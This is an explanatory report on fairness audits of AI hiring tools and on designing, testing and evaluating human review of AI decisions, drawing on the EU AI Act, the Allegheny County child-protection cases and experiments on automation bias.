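The objection that the field is young has some force. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, but there is still no agreement on what a fairness audit should measure. A register can show who the auditors are and what methods they say they use, but not whether those methods are sound. That is a reason not to treat registration as a mark of quality, and the state must publish a statement that it does not endorse the listed auditors. It is a weaker reason to reject a register altogether, because without one clients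 have no central place to find an auditor's methods and the public has no obvious place to report a bad auditor.

### How financial auditing compares

Supporters of AI audits often point to financial auditing, in which companies also choose and pay their own auditors. That arrangement failed at the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted the consulting that auditors can sell to companies they audit, made a committee of each company's board responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

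| Condition | Audits of companies listed in the US | New York City's bias audits | California's AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Every listed company, each year | Employers whose tools meet the legal definition, as they judge it | No new duty to have one |
| What to measure | Detailed accounting rules | A formula for impact ratios, with no minimum | Industry standards, where they exist |
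| Who may audit | Registered accounting firms | Anyone who meets the independence test | Registered auditors, from 2029 |
| Who checks the auditors | A public board that inspects firms | No dedicated body | The state agency, after a report of misconduct |
| What the auditor can see | The company's books, and misleading the auditor is illegal | What the employer and vendor agree to provide | No right of access, but the auditor must report material gaps |
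| What the public sees | The accounts and the auditor's opinion | A summary of the results | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |

Even together, these conditions do not guarantee a good audit. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably did not exist, even though its auditor had approved its accounts for years.

Financial audits also have readers who can act on them. An investor who distrusts a company's accounts can sell the shares or, in some cases, sue the auditor. Local Law 144 relies on job seekers to put similar pressure on employers by avoiding unfair tools. But someone who needs work may not be able to turn down an employer because of its tool's impact ratio, so a regulator has to apply more of that pressure on their behalf.

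Agreeing on what to measure will probably take the longest, because fairness measures conflict with one another. A right of access to vendors' models would need a law that applies beyond one city. Inspection is the easiest condition to add, because DCWP could re-examine published audits, as the Comptroller's auditors did, and repeat this every year under existing law.

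## Designing human review

A fairness audit can show that a hiring tool rejects too many women, but not which women it scored wrongly. Human review is meant to find individual mistakes like these. How well it works depends on the role the organisation gives reviewers and whether they can tell a wrong output from a right one.

### Five ways to involve a person

| Arrangement | Where it suits | Example | Main weakness |
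|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides, with AI advice | Few cases, time to think, serious harm | A judge considers a risk score before sentencing | The judge may give the score too much weight |
| A person approves each output before it takes effect | Moderate volume, mistakes that are hard to undo | A radiologist signs off a report that AI drafted | Approval becomes a habit |
| A person reviews a sample or flagged cases | High volume, mistakes that the organisation can reverse | A benefits office checks some of the claims a model closes | Errors in the other cases stand |
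| A person watches and can step in | Continuous operation, with enough warning to act | An air traffic controller monitors predicted flight paths | Attention fades when little goes wrong |
| A person hears appeals | Any volume, if people can wait for a correction | A rejected applicant asks for a new assessment | Many people never appeal |

A person monitoring a system needs time to understand a problem and act on it, so monitoring cannot prevent harm that happens within seconds. Where harm could happen that fast, the organisation has to restrict in advance what the system can do, as with many AI agents.

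Whether human review has to come before a decision depends on how severe a mistake would be. A benefits office that wrongly closes a claim can reopen it and pay what it owes, but no later review can undo the months Angela Lipps spent in jail after a facial-recognition match.

Appeals are cheap because an organisation pays for a review only when someone complains. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects that appeals rely on people who have already been harmed to ask for help. Many lack the knowledge or means to do so, and a correction can come too late.

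Organisations can combine these arrangements. The bank with the CV screener could have recruiters check the applications the tool is least sure about and a random sample of the rest, and let any rejected applicant appeal.

### When review reduces errors

A reviewer can correct the AI's mistakes but can also overrule it when it is right. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, h the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is:

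e(1 − h) + f(1 − e)

This is lower than e only if:

h × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 40% of them but wrongly overrides 5% of the 900 correct outputs. The reviewer removes 40 errors and adds 45, so the total rises to 105, even though the reviewer is eight times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one.

The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for a reviewer to help. If a reviewer corrects 40% of the AI's wrong outputs (h = 40%) and the AI is wrong 10% of the time, review reduces total errors only if the reviewer spoils fewer than 4.4% of the correct outputs. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, that limit falls to 0.4%.

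In-Mind describes a hypothetical medical tool that is right in 90% of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, and the doctors always follow their own judgement. In 1,000 cases, they correct 80 of the tool's 100 errors but change 180 correct answers to wrong ones, which leaves 200 errors. The doctors can improve on the tool only if they know when to defer to it.

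The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but often they are not. If the 40 corrected errors were missed tumours and the 45 new ones were unnecessary follow-up scans, the review was probably worthwhile. An organisation can allow for this by multiplying each side of the inequality by the harm that one error of that kind causes.

Reviewing fewer cases can also produce better results. Suppose the system flags 200 of the 1,000 cases as doubtful, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. The same reviewer, checking only the flagged cases, corrects 24 errors and spoils 7 of the 140 correct outputs. The total number of errors falls to 83, with only a fifth of the cases reviewed. The result depends on how well the system flags errors, because the 40 errors in unflagged cases go uncorrected.

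The formula also shows why the number of overrides is a poor measure of a reviewer. The reviewer who left 105 errors made 85 overrides. Another who made 80 good overrides and 5 bad ones would have the same override rate but leave 25 errors. A very low override rate can still matter, because European data protection guidance warns that a reviewer who almost always agrees with the system may not count as real human involvement.

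### How long review takes

In the hiring records that Bommasani and colleagues studied, the average position drew about 2,400 applications. A recruiter who spends two minutes on each would need 80 hours, or two full working weeks, to review 2,400 applications. A recruiter with one eight-hour day would have 12 seconds for each.

An employer that will not pay for 80 hours of review should review fewer applications, but review each one properly. A random sample of 300 takes ten hours. If the tool is wrong about 1% of applicants, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one error, though the recruiter still has to recognise it. Sampling helps the employer judge how well the tool works, but it does not help most of the applicants the tool was wrong about.

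### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers benefit most from information that the AI lacks. A recruiter who sees the same CV as the tool, and is no better at judging it, has little reason to overrule the tool, but one who can phone the applicant about an employment gap may learn something that changes the decision. Reviewers also need to know where the tool is weak. The English misconduct panel that judged a student on a Turnitin result did not consider whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

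Explanations of the AI's output help reviewers less dependably than they seem to. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. Having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation is more promising, though it takes longer because they have to assess the case from the beginning.

Training should cover how the particular tool fails and reviewers' temptation to go along with its output. Reviewers also need regular practice at making the decision without AI, because people lose skills they do not use. Clear rules also help. In a case about the automated screening of air passengers, the EU's Court of Justice required member states to give clear and precise rules to the officials who review the matches.

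A reviewer must have the authority to change the result and must not be penalised for using it. Managers can undermine that authority even when they allow overrides. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns about productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Some agencies also require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override. This discourages careless overrides, but it also discourages justified ones if accepting the output takes one click. Asking reviewers to explain a sample of their acceptances too would make the burden more even.

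Finally, the organisation needs to record the outcome of each decision, because h and f can't be calculated without knowing whether the reviewer or the tool was right. An employer could interview a random sample of the applicants on whom the recruiter and the tool disagreed. Without such a check, the recruiter never finds out that a rejected candidate was good.

### What Article 14 asks of the design

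Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which will apply to hiring tools from December 2027, lists what overseers of a high-risk system must be able to do. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, divide the list into abilities to understand the system and abilities to act on it. For the bank's CV screener, it could lead to the following design:

| The overseer must be able to | A design that would help |
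|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | A list of the kinds of CV it reads badly, and an alert when errors increase |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A screen that hides the score until the recruiter has recorded a view |
| Interpret the output correctly | Figures on how past applicants with the same score performed at interview |
| Disregard or override the output | A button that advances an applicant whatever the score |
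| Stop the system | A switch that turns off scoring, and a manual process to replace it |

The provider must identify suitable oversight measures before putting the system on the market. It can build them into the system or leave the deployer to carry them out. The measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so the Act does not specify which of the five arrangements to use.

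Under *Article 14*, a deployer of a system that identifies people from biometric data, such as their faces, may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate, although a wrong match can do great damage when these authorities act on it.

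The bank can't avoid the Act's other duties by having a recruiter sign off each score, because the European Commission's draft guidelines make no exception for systems with a human in the loop (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026).

### The framework in "Keeping an Eye on AI"

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but does not define "effective". *Keeping an Eye on AI*, published in May 2026 by researchers in computer science, psychology, law and other fields, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when necessary, with the aim of "sufficiently mitigating risks in the use of an AI system for a specific ...". By this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, so an organisation cannot show that its oversight is effective by pointing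 to a reviewer's job description.

The framework describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this:

- Handover means that a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- Error detection means that a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
- Synergy means that people override the AI when it is wrong and rely on it when it is right, until the two together do better than either alone. It requires a low f as well as a high h.

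The framework also divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone handles individual outputs before they cause harm. In the systemic layer, developers or other specialists review results across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. In each layer, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then check the effect of their intervention.

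Monitoring can fail because overseers lack the right information, overlook it or misinterpret it. Intervention can fail because they lack the authority, skill or willingness to act, or because nothing they could do would work in time. Knowing the cause helps an organisation choose a remedy. For example, more training will not help a reviewer who notices every error but has no power to correct it.

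In the framework's hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded video interviews and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription mistakes, which are worse for applicants whose first language is not English. A hiring manager gets warnings about sound quality and transcription errors and can ignore the score. Technicians compare scores across groups, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is a fairness issue. Any of the three can alert the others, and the technicians and compliance officers can stop the scoring.

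Writing this down exposed the risk that, with two people formally responsible for oversight, each might leave a problem to the other. The example does not set an error rate at which the manager must ignore a score, and leaves that to training and discretion. The researchers applied their template to four fields, including air traffic control and insulin delivery, and found that it revealed risks they might have missed. They did not measure whether it reduces harm, so it is better treated as a planning tool than as a proven method.

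### Can oversight make decisions fairer?

Corrêa and colleagues identify three ways in which oversight is supposed to serve fairness. Overseers can counteract discrimination. They give the law someone to hold responsible, since an AI system cannot be liable. They can also bring empathy, for example when a manager learns that an employee is missing deadlines because of a death in the family. The three authors conclude that the AI Act only partly supports these aims, and point to four gaps:

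- The provider chooses the technical measures but may not know where and on whom the deployer will use the system.
- Article 14 concentrates on technical features and does not mention how the deployer should organise the work.
- The Act assumes that explanations help overseers and ignores the risk that they create false confidence.
- Nothing guarantees overseers enough time.

The last criticism is slightly too strong, because deployers must give overseers "the necessary support", which a court could interpret as including time. The first is more serious, because if the provider's software always displays the score at once, the bank cannot make recruiters form their own view before seeing it. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that providers and deployers plan oversight together before first use, that providers offer adjustable interfaces, and that deployers test the overseers' tasks and set out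 when and for how long overseers perform them. A large bank could write these measures into its purchase contract without waiting for the law to change.

They argue from law and do not test whether overseers reduce discrimination. There is reason to doubt that overseers do, because a recruiter who opens one file at a time cannot see a gap between groups. Detecting such a gap requires an audit, which belongs in the systemic layer. Empathy also has risks, since reviewers may feel more of it for people like themselves. Green cites evidence that US judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score.

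### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame, even if they had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's original automatic braking did not work while that software was driving. But attention soon turned to the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking down. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

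Elish finds the same pattern in older accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, partly because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving pilots who were used to monitoring it to fly the plane themselves. The plane crashed less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. In both cases, news reports focused on human error.

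Operators sometimes do deserve blame. Police believed that Vasquez was streaming a television show, and Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. But Vasquez's guilt does not remove Uber's responsibility for designing a job that required someone to sit through long periods of inactivity and then react within seconds, which people are known to do badly.

Elish's cases show that blame can fall in the wrong place, but they don't show how often this happens. She also describes a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Blame fell on the manufacturer, perhaps because months of investigation came before the publicity.

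If a recruiter who has 12 seconds to review each application approves a tool's discriminatory rejection, the employer can say that a person made the decision. The employer should therefore record who chose the tool, who set the workload and what the reviewer could see, so that investigators can trace those choices to the managers who made them.

### Who should have to prove that review works

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that most evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a bad system and to blame junior staff for it.

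His example is a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court let judges use it in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without it. But the tool has a purpose only if it changes some decisions, so it needs to be good enough to do that.

Green would therefore require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, he would base AI's role on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs, meaning how far someone has to weigh conflicting aims in an individual case.

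| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with AI where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only AI | Mainly or only people, with AI where research shows a benefit |

If people and AI are to work together, the agency would test the combination first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use it. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system before the agency could use it.

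Green's evidence is from 2021 or earlier, and it is not all negative. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Public approval would also be a heavy requirement for a private employer's CV screener. But Green's central demand holds even if reviewers sometimes succeed. An organisation that relies on human review to call its system safe should have to show that the reviewers catch errors, as it would for any other safety measure. Likewise, an organisation that wants to remove its reviewers because the AI is more accurate should have to prove that it is.

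### Dignity and accountability

Human review can serve purposes other than accuracy. Someone who loses a job or a benefit can reasonably want a person to consider their circumstances, give reasons and answer for the result. In-Mind criticises the AI Act for concentrating on risk and neglecting other purposes of oversight, such as letting people understand and contest decisions. These purposes can justify a reviewer even if the number of errors stays the same.

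Respect for the person affected and accountability for the decision do not justify a reviewer who only clicks "approve". To respect the person, the reviewer has to listen to them and be able to change the decision. To be accountable, the reviewer has to understand the decision well enough to defend it. A recruiter with 12 seconds per application does not have time to do either.

There is also a limit to how many extra errors dignity can justify. In the earlier example, the 45 people whose correct decisions the reviewer changed to wrong ones have a complaint too. An organisation can reduce this conflict by offering a proper hearing to everyone who receives an unfavourable decision, and by telling them clearly about it. People the AI correctly accepted then keep their result, and those it refused can put their case to someone with the power to change the decision.

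## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

An organisation can test its reviewers by giving them cases whose right answers it already knows and attaching a wrong AI recommendation to some of them. Researchers use much the same method, and their results vary. Some people copied a biased tool's recommendations almost exactly, while child-protection staff departed from faulty scores even though nobody had told them about the fault.

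### How to run the test

The bank with the CV screener could take 400 past applications, half from women and half from men, and have a panel of senior recruiters agree on which ones deserved an interview. It would then attach a recommendation to each application, 80 of them wrong. Some of the errors should be recommendations to reject good candidates, and others to advance weak ones, because reviewers may notice one kind of error and miss the other. The recruiters being tested should know that the bank runs such tests, but not which applications are part of one.

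A randomly chosen group of recruiters should judge the same applications without seeing the AI's recommendations. Otherwise the bank cannot tell whether the AI misled a recruiter or the recruiter would have got the case wrong anyway. The bank can then compare the accuracy of recruiters alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

Suppose the recruiters who see the recommendations produce these results:

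| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Errors the recruiters corrected | 12 (30%) | 24 (60%) | 36 (45%) |
| Correct recommendations | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Correct recommendations they wrongly overrode | 16 (10%) | 8 (5%) | 24 (7.5%) |
| Errors after review | 44 | 24 | 68 |

Review reduced total errors from 80 to 68 but increased errors for women from 40 to 44. The bank would have missed the increase if it had looked only at the total.

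The test contains far more errors than ordinary work does, so the bank also has to apply the two percentages to the tool's real error rate. If the tool is normally wrong in 200 of 4,000 cases, these recruiters would correct 90 errors but overturn 285 correct recommendations, raising the number of errors from 200 to 395. The real result could be worse, because people who rarely see errors tend to stop looking for them.

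Agreement rates alone do not show whether the AI changed reviewers' minds. Campagner et al. (2026) applied more detailed measures to about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians. The clinicians' answers matched the AI's in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's influence and the appropriateness of their reliance on it varied between studies.

### Do reviewers correct a discriminatory tool?

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each choose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they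 chose had done.

About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that used neither gender nor nationality. The researchers told both AI groups how their AI worked, and warned the people using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

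The professionals followed both AIs equally often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The advice still affected who was chosen. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, and the generic AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians.

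The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it. The 13 who were interviewed afterwards said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Reviewers who think this way are unlikely to challenge a biased tool that their company has chosen.

In Wilson, Sim and colleagues' *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), people followed biased advice much more closely. The researchers recruited 575 people online in the United States, 528 of whom provided usable data. Participants had four minutes to pick three of five CVs for a job. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and served as a check on attention. Because participants had to pick three people, one racial group always got more places than the other. The AI was simulated, so the researchers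 could set its bias. For well-paid jobs the results were:

| The AI's advice | White share of the AI's recommendations | How often participants chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Recommended only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Recommended only the other group | 0% | 9% |

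Participants resisted the AI's recommendations slightly when its bias was total. When the bias was moderate, at levels based on real language models, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. For well-paid jobs, even participants who rated the advice as poor were 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates when the AI recommended only candidates from the other group.

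The design probably made these participants easy to sway. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and nobody had mentioned bias to them. The European professionals, who had money at stake and had been warned, followed the advice less, but they did not cancel out the bias either.

### Errors that reviewers leave in place

A biased recommendation can look reasonable in any single case. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether experts correct a mistake that they can easily check. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, making the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The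 researchers randomly told teachers that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system.

When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After allowing for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the distance by 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

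The teachers left nearly half of a three-point error in place even when they believed a colleague had made it, so much of this failure had nothing to do with AI. The AI label made them somewhat worse at correcting marks that were too harsh, but not marks that were too lenient. Goulas and colleagues suggest that this is because people take strictness as a sign of competence. Teachers who rated the grader as more able did correct harsh marks less, but they gave those ratings after marking and may have been justifying what they had done.

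The label had a clear effect only among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, though the differences between subgroups are less certain. An employer's most technically confident recruiters may therefore not be its best reviewers. The experiment did not test hiring, but if the pattern also holds there, recruiters would be more likely to miss the tool's mistake when it rejects a good candidate than when it advances a weak one.

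Reviewers can also make good advice worse. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Switzerland, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a maths test. Participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and another person's, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the estimate they chose unchanged, and others could adjust it.

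Letting people adjust the algorithm's estimate raised the share who chose to use it from 66% to 73%. Those who could adjust it were also more confident in their predictions, but their average error was slightly higher, at 18.0 percentile points compared with 17.4 for those who could not.

Participants adjusted 64% of the estimates with smaller errors but only 60% of the least accurate quarter, and when they adjusted those, they made smaller changes. They had no way of knowing which estimates were badly wrong, because they saw only the same nine facts about each student as the algorithm used and never learned the true result. A recruiter who reads the same CV as the tool, and never hears how rejected applicants would have done, is in much the same position.

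### Child-protection staff who departed from faulty scores

The best-documented case of reviewers catching errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016 a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later need to be removed from home or be reported again. The county then found that a technical fault had made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

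The staff took the tool into account, investigating a larger share of high-risk cases and a smaller share of low-risk ones after it was introduced. But their decisions matched the correct scores better than the faulty ones they were shown. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. The investigations supported their judgement, as more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores were then accepted for services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

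Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where the tool labelled cases as "mandatory" and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They declined to investigate 34% of all cases with this label and 43% of those labelled by mistake. They still investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases, though some of these may have deserved it for reasons the score did not capture. Many of the faulty scores were also close to the correct ones, so this was a milder test than one with a tool that fails badly.

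Staff also kept the tool from widening a racial gap. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, estimated what would have happened if the county had simply followed the scores:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
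| Tool alone (estimate) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The gap in staff decisions hardly changed when they began using the tool, so staff kept out most of the disparity it would have added. The figures do not show which gap would have been right, because nobody knows how many children in the uninvestigated cases were in danger.

The same researchers first reported that the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it. After the county sent corrected data, the tool alone was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is better. Before removing its reviewers because of a difference this small, an organisation should check whether the difference holds when the data change.

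### Trials that measured harm

Two randomised trials also measured what happened to the people affected. One, *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), took place at an American child-protection agency where teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate. Across 4,681 cases, the researchers randomised whether the team could see a score for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. Using the score was voluntary, and teams looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

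Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the agency investigated no more families overall. The reduction did not come from investigating the highest-scoring children more often. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the tool saved them from searching through a family's history and let them give more attention to facts outside the score, such as a recent change at home. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases. Differences in harm by ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink, but the change was not statistically significant.

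The second trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), covered breast-cancer screening in about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read the riskiest. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but chance could explain that difference.

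*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, while extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own judgement as independent, although both were partly based on the same image, so agreement between the two was weaker confirmation than they assumed. The Swedish programme may have done better partly because it changed who read which scan as well as what radiologists saw.

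Both trials show that professionals with AI can do better than professionals without it. Justifying a reviewer requires evidence that AI with a reviewer does better than AI alone, but neither trial had a group in which AI decided alone. Such a live comparison was legally and practically impossible for Grimon and Mills, who instead estimate from simulations that the social workers in their trial outperformed the algorithm.

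### People and AI compared with the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have twice combined the results of many experiments on this comparison. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly of older kinds of AI. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers generative AI and draws on almost entirely different papers. Both express results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. A g of 0.5 means the first result is better by half a standard deviation, and a negative g means it is worse.

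| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people did better on average with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. More capable AI has not changed this pattern. The newer estimate has weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested AI alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

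The averages also conceal large differences. In the 2024 analysis, combinations beat both people and AI when the people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), and fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows both outcomes with the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
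|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task can probably also tell when the AI has got it wrong. Participants judged hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI. Human review is therefore likely to work poorly where AI outperforms the reviewers, unless they have information the AI lacks.

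### What the successful reviewers had

The hotline staff in Allegheny County had such knowledge. They had heard the call and could check the county's records, which still held the correct information that the faulty software had misread. They had also made these decisions for years before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both the access to information and the experience mattered, and they ask whether staff who start work after a tool is introduced will be as good at spotting its mistakes. The same question applies to employers that now train recruiters only on AI-ranked lists.

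Independent information is not enough if people do not use it. The Greek teachers had a list of right and wrong answers and still gave the suggested mark too much weight. It is also hard to tell why some reviewers succeeded, because they were mostly professionals making real decisions, while many of the unsuccessful ones were online participants with little at stake. The results for the European professionals and the Greek teachers suggest that expertise alone does not solve the problem.

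Whether reviewers catch an error also depends on the kind of error. A social worker can notice that a score does not fit a particular family, but a reviewer cannot tell from a single case that a tool favours some candidates over equally good ones.

### Which remedies help

#### Warnings and training

Warning people that the AI can be wrong helps a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of participants who had received a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. The warning also made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias. But in another of the experiments, people who were warned and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without AI. Warning the European professionals did not stop the generic AI from shifting their choices against women.

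Wilson, Sim and colleagues tried an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status and is common in workplace bias training. Taking the test before choosing CVs shifted choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13%. The evidence for this is weak, because no direct comparison between people who took the test before choosing and those who took it afterwards was statistically significant. The test also did not significantly change how strongly the AI's advice influenced people.

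Training on how a specific tool fails is more promising in principle, but none of these experiments tested a full course. The team that ran the Greek experiment is developing one for teachers. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see "how and when their judgment is likely to go astray".

#### Explanations

Researchers have studied explanations of AI output far more than the results justify. In a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. A separate meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that explanations add little to the benefit of the AI's advice alone, and that studies with weaker methods tended to report larger benefits.

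The October 2026 analysis is more favourable. People using generative AI improved more on their unaided performance when the AI gave explanations. But the researchers report no such link for the harder test of whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone.

#### Deciding before seeing the advice

Hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded a view has more consistent support. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed their judgements more when they saw it before making their own. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that researchers at Columbia University saw the same pattern with medical questions, among both physicians and the public.

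However, this order may make people keep their first answer even when the AI is right, a tendency that Campagner et al. call self-anchoring. The bank should therefore check how the change affects both the number of errors caught and the number of wrong overrides.

#### Feedback

Reviewers can learn when to trust a tool if they find out which decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that participants received such feedback in only 10. When people received both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30, though the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no benefit). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (g = −0.31).

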